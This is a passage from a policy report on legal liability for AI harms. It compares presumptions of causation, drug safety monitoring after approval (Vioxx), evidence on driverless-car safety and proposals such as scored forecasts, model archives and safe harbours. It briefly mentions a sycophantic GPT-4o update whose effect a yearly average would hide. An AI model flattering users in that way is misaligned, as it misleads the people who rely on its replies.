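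Funds also weaken the incentive to make models safer if every developer pays the same levy per user. Charging safer developers less would require estimates of how much harm each developer's models cause, which regulators and courts now lack.

### Errors and remaining evidence

Each rule shifts the cost of mistakes to someone:

| Rule | Missing fact it replaces | Who bears the cost of error | Evidence still needed |
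|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption after non-disclosure | The defect | Developers that withhold evidence about a safe product | A plausible claim and a causal link |
| EU presumption for typical damage | Causation in the individual case | Developers that can't prove the injury would have happened anyway | A defect and, usually, similar cases |
| EU presumption for excessive difficulty | Full proof of a defect or causation | Developers, when the likely explanation is wrong | Proof that the explanation is likely |
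| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | The link from fault to output | Careless developers whose carelessness made no difference | Fault, and a link from output to harm |
| Strict liability | Carelessness and its link to the harm | Developers that took every reasonable precaution | That the system caused the harm |
| Heeding presumption | What the user would have done after a warning | Developers whose warning the user would have ignored | That a warning was missing |
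| Causal-link rule | Whether the careless part of the conduct mattered | Careless developers whose carelessness made no difference | That the carelessness raised the risk of this kind of harm |
| Market-share liability | Which developer's model was involved | Developers of safer models | Market shares, and that such models caused the harm |
| Malfunction doctrine | What the developer did wrong | Careful developers with rare failures | That the malfunction caused the harm |
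| Proportional liability | Whether causation passes 50 percent | Injured people who receive too little, and developers that pay for injuries they didn't cause | A reliable probability of causation |
| No-fault fund | Carelessness, and often causation and the developer's identity | Whoever pays the levy, and injured people whom the conditions exclude | A defensible list of injuries |

None of these rules requires an explanation of why the model produced its output, so courts can apply them without mature interpretability research. Courts have more trouble when there is no evidence of general causation, meaning that a type of output can cause a type of harm. It is clear enough how an AI system caused a loss from a refund or a break-in, but when someone self-harms after a conversation, nearly every rule depends on some evidence that such replies can injure people. Lawmakers could presume this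 too, but developers would then have to pay for users' injuries that might have happened anyway.

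## Research linking tests before release to harms afterward

Researchers could supply some of that missing evidence by checking whether the systems that do badly in tests are the ones that later injure people. Medicine and driverless cars are useful precedents, because people in both fields collect evidence before and after release.

### Medicines before and after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration generally requires at least two adequate, well-controlled trials before it approves a new drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Most of these trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as The Hospitalist reports. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Trials can therefore catch common, early harms, but rare or slow ones are usually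 found only after approval.

A 2017 JAMA study by Downing, Shah and colleagues (abstract in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

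Some facts known when a drug was approved predicted later safety problems. Downing and colleagues found that psychiatric drugs had safety events at 3.78 times the rate of other drugs, and that drugs with accelerated approval had them at 2.20 times the rate of drugs without it. A regulator can use such figures to decide which products to watch most closely. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for AI models.

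Merck's VIGOR trial raised the possibility that its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks, but did not settle the question. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999 and received the trial results in June 2000. In the trial, 8,076 arthritis patients took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5 percent of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group.

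The relative risk of heart attack with rofecoxib compared with naproxen was about 5. Rofecoxib caused about 80 percent of the heart attacks in its group if naproxen has no effect on the heart, but it may have caused none if naproxen prevents four heart attacks in five. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that the trial had no placebo group to distinguish these possibilities. The trial's investigators speculated that naproxen protected the heart.

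Scientists urged the FDA to request more safety trials of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, but the agency required only label changes, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes were added in April 2002. In September 2004, a trial found that after 18 months of treatment, patients taking Vioxx had more of both than those taking placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month, after more than 80 million people had used it.

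*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a study of documents released in the lawsuits against Merck. The study found that the data had been manipulated to play down safety results. The published report of one Merck trial had omitted some participants' deaths, information that doctors could have used years earlier.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, investigated whether British medical records could have revealed the drug's danger sooner. They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This case-crossover design removes confounding by anything about a person that stays the same, such as sex or genes.

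With only the first two years of records, this method gave a relative risk of 3.94 (95 percent confidence interval 1.88 to 8.25). A comparison between different patients found a significant effect only with three years of records. Two years of records would have run to May 2001, almost a year after the FDA received VIGOR. That was too late to provide the first warning, but the records could have helped answer the question VIGOR left open, because this method didn't depend on a comparison with naproxen.

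A court would still have found it hard to choose which figure to use. Over the whole period, the case-crossover method gave a relative risk of 1.83, which implies a 45 percent probability of causation, and the comparison between patients gave 1.18, which implies 15 percent. The early estimate of 3.94 implies 75 percent. The case-crossover figures may be too high, because use of a new drug grows after launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period even if it is harmless.

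### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As with rare chatbot failures, 95 percent confidence requires a failure-free run of about 3 divided by the rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release, and that regulations should be able to change as evidence arrives.

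Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company's *Safety Impact*. That is almost the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small. The total also combines miles driven by many versions of Waymo's software.

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95 percent reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is at least about 85 percent.

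*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The estimate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city, which range from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

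In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35 percent reduction in crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures cover different crashes and years. They also use different baselines. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS study uses the average for the whole urban area. Both baselines are reasonable, and results can depend heavily on which one is used, even when everyone agrees on what counts as a crash.

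Insurance claims provide a check closer to what courts do. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than among drivers of the newest cars.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

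Drug and car researchers can count rare harms over years because the product changes slowly or because they combine its versions. Combining versions is riskier for chatbots. The sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, so a yearly average for "ChatGPT" would have hidden most of its effect. Many model versions also remain in use for less than the two years it would have taken to detect rofecoxib's harm in British records.

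Exposure to AI is also harder to connect to harm, because developers usually have records of use but not of any harm that followed. By contrast, British medical records contain both prescriptions and heart attacks, and a driverless car's operator knows both its mileage and its crashes.

The baseline is the hardest part to copy for chatbots. A taxi ride without Waymo would probably have had a human driver. Without a chatbot, the man in the example might have called a friend, used a search engine, found a worse chatbot or talked to nobody. If two chatbots are compared instead, a difference could mean that one harms people or that the other helps them, as with rofecoxib and naproxen. This matters less for a negligence claim, which rests on a comparison between versions.

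The case-crossover method wouldn't correct for distressed people seeking out chatbots, because a person's distress and chatbot use may both rise just before an injury.

Developers have one advantage over drug companies in that they can release an update to randomly chosen users first. Researchers could then compare injuries between users of the new and old versions. A large developer could find enough distressed users to detect an increase in a rare injury. But if the other users got the update soon afterward, there would be little time for injuries to happen. Researchers would also need users' consent to link accounts to medical records, and people in distress might be less likely to give it.

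### Publishing and scoring forecasts

A developer could publish its forecasts before each release and let someone else score them. OpenAI came close when it registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 and later checked them against real conversations. For driverless cars, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The later reduction in serious crashes is consistent with this result, but nobody had turned the simulation into a forecast for the whole service, so the result can't be scored as a prediction.

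Forecasts would mainly help regulators, who could learn how much to trust each developer's tests. They could also help a court decide what a developer should have foreseen. They require little work beyond the testing, although someone has to run graders over private conversations. Publishing a forecast that a model will occasionally help with weapons could encourage attackers to keep trying, so a regulator might keep those forecasts confidential until the model is retired.

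A developer could forecast only easy categories, or choose the grader that makes its forecast look right. To prevent this, a regulator would have to fix the categories in advance and have an outsider grade a sample of the real conversations. The score should also compare each forecast with a baseline that assumes nothing will change. OpenAI's method did not beat that baseline overall.

If forecasts really beat the simple assumption in three releases out of four, a standard statistical test would need about 23 releases to have an 80 percent chance of showing it, so several developers would have to take part. A positive result would still show only that the forecasts predict bad replies. To show that they predict harm, researchers would have to find that versions with worse forecasts also led to more injuries per user.

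### Keeping old versions for investigators

An archive of released models would help courts most, because a reliable replay has to start from the right model version and tool state. Some of the tools for this exist, such as Replicate's version codes and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's method of restoring an agent's environment. Aviation has required something similar for software. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes DO-178C, a standard that requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life so that authorities can audit it.

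Storing weights is cheap. A model with two trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes, which would cost roughly $100 a month to store at typical cloud prices. Keeping the model in working order would cost more, because old weights need compatible software, suitable chips and engineers who know how to run them. Each extra copy also increases the risk of theft.

Privacy is a stronger objection. An agent's tool state can include a customer's email, files and passwords, and a log of every chatbot conversation would be a tempting target for hackers and governments. As a compromise, a company could keep every version's weights and system prompt for several years, but keep full logs only after someone reports an injury. If it deleted all other conversations after 30 days, though, someone who spent two months in hospital before reporting an injury would be too late.

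A developer could run a blind test of its archive by giving investigators 100 conversations from a year earlier and several archived versions of the model under code names. If the investigators could tell which version wrote which replies, and each version misbehaved as often in replays as it had in use, a court would have good reason to trust a replay of the man's conversation.

### Using the same categories in tests and reports

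The IIHS study shows how hard it is to compare crash records when their categories don't match. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, such as cars scraping their undercarriages or crashing under manual control. They read the remaining 736 accounts and judged that 22 percent were at least possibly serious enough for a reasonable person to have called the police. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. In June 2025, the US government brought its reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports.

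Comparing rates with different units can also be misleading. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo warns that comparing one company's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make an average fleet look far more dangerous than it is. AI developers could make the same mistake by comparing a rate per message in tests with a rate per user in incident reports.

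Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of use, such as miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that monthly incidents involving driverless cars rose very slightly while incidents per mile fell. Either trend could be due to chance, and the mileage data covered only California, while the incident data also covered other places. No American rule requires companies to report mileage nationally, and among the driverless operators IIHS considered, only Waymo published enough data to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This lets it include every company, but it can't show which ones crash more often.

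For chatbots, a shared list of harm categories would help regulators check whether tests cover the harms people suffer, and would help courts by making general causation easier to study. OpenAI already uses the same graders before and after release, but nobody outside the company reports injuries in those categories. A report would need separate entries for the chatbot's behaviour, the injury and the number of conversations or users. The direct cost would be modest, though injury reports contain sensitive medical details.

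A fixed list of harm categories can miss new problems, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy, so each report should include a written account that researchers can reclassify later. Companies may also put incidents into milder categories. The list would be working if independent readers usually assigned a report to the same category, and if model versions that gave more unsafe replies about self-harm in tests also had more reports of self-harm per million users.

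### Giving outside experts query access

Stewart proposes letting people test a decision by changing its inputs, with licensed representatives running the tests in high-stakes cases. Changing one input may be enough to test a lender's program, but a chatbot can reply differently to the same input, so an expert would have to run each version of the conversation hundreds of times.

Government testers such as AISI already get controlled access to some models before release, but no comparable scheme seems to exist for injured people. Such a scheme would help plaintiffs most, especially those who can't obtain the evidence they need in litigation. It could also help a regulator investigate a pattern of complaints.

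The computing is affordable. If an expert replays a 100,000-token conversation 1,000 times with a safeguard and 1,000 times without it, processing the inputs would cost about $1,000 at $5 per million tokens, probably much less than the expert's fee. Security is a greater concern, because an expert with few restrictions could extract dangerous information or use the replies to train a copy of the model. The developer could limit queries to variations on the recorded conversation and log them.

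Such access also makes it easier to search for convenient results. If an expert tries 20 changes that have no effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to matter, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The expert should therefore register the changes in advance, and both sides should see every run. Developers should follow the same rules when they use replays in their defence.

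Researchers could test whether query access is enough to explain a chatbot's harmful reply before any court relies on it. They could build several chatbots, remove a safeguard from some of them, and ask two groups of experts whether the missing safeguard explains a harmful reply. One group would have only query access, and the other would have full access, including the weights. If the first group were right nearly as often as the second, courts could usually let developers keep their weights secret.

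### Protecting test results

Developers might test more if the results were less damaging to them in court, or if testing helped them there. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes that the law presume AI behaves less predictably than people do. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing a full analysis of its model's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of real uses.

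A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. Kierans and colleagues' closest working example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available. They suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to document their safety work and have a federal body certify it.

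A liability cap works like the asset limit in Shavell's model, so it would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm larger than the cap. It would change nothing for a developer whose assets were worth less than the cap, so it would offer that developer little reward for testing.

Keeping test results out of court altogether would be a mistake, because the man needs them to show what the developer knew, and the rofecoxib documents came to light through litigation. It seems better for courts to admit the results as evidence of fault and causation, but not award punitive damages on the basis of a test that the developer had promptly reported to a regulator and acted on. This would mostly help ex-ante regulation, by producing more tests, while preserving most of their value for liability. Injured people would give up some possible damages.

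The conditions for a safe harbour would have to require good tests, not just common ones. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. A safe harbour for any developer that ran the industry's usual tests would abandon that principle and give the industry a reason to keep those tests weak.

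Nobody has measured how much testing the fear of liability prevents, so the benefit of any safe harbour is uncertain. Comparing states with and without one wouldn't reveal much, because a developer tests a model once and releases it everywhere. Lawmakers could instead measure the effect by first protecting tests for only some harms, such as encouraging self-harm or delusions. If developers then ran more of those tests and fixed more faults before release, while their testing for unprotected harms stayed the same, the protection probably caused the improvement.
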